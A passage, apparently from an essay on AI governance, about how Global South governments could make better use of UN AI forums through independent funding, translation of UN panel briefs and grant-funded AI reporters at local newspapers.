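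Money would help governments use the seats they already have. Members of the expert study groups that Abungu and colleagues recommend need salaries, and delegates need staff to read several hundred pages before a meeting. But if AI companies or their home governments paid, southern experts might hesitate to criticise them. A shared fund controlled by southern governments would reduce this risk, as long as the money did not just go to whichever ministry was already most enthusiastic about AI.

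Translation is cheaper and would help with a different problem, which is that the UN's six official languages include English, French, Spanish and Arabic, but not Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili or Hausa. The UN panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports, which would be the easiest documents to translate and read out on local radio. Oweke notes that the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the full reports, so translators should keep the caveats. Translation alone would meet few of Buchanan and Keohane's conditions, since someone still has to explain what a finding means for Mozambique.

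Journalists could explain this, but paying them to cover a particular risk would be a mistake. If an American foundation concerned about extinction paid for articles about it in Kenyan newspapers, the fear would look more foreign and be easier to attack. A funder could instead pay for a full-time AI reporter for three years, publish the terms of the grant and let the newspaper choose the stories. The reporter might spend the whole time on police cameras and data workers. If she did so after reading the safety reports and talking to the people who wrote them, there would be at least some evidence that the newspaper had chosen not to cover catastrophic risks.
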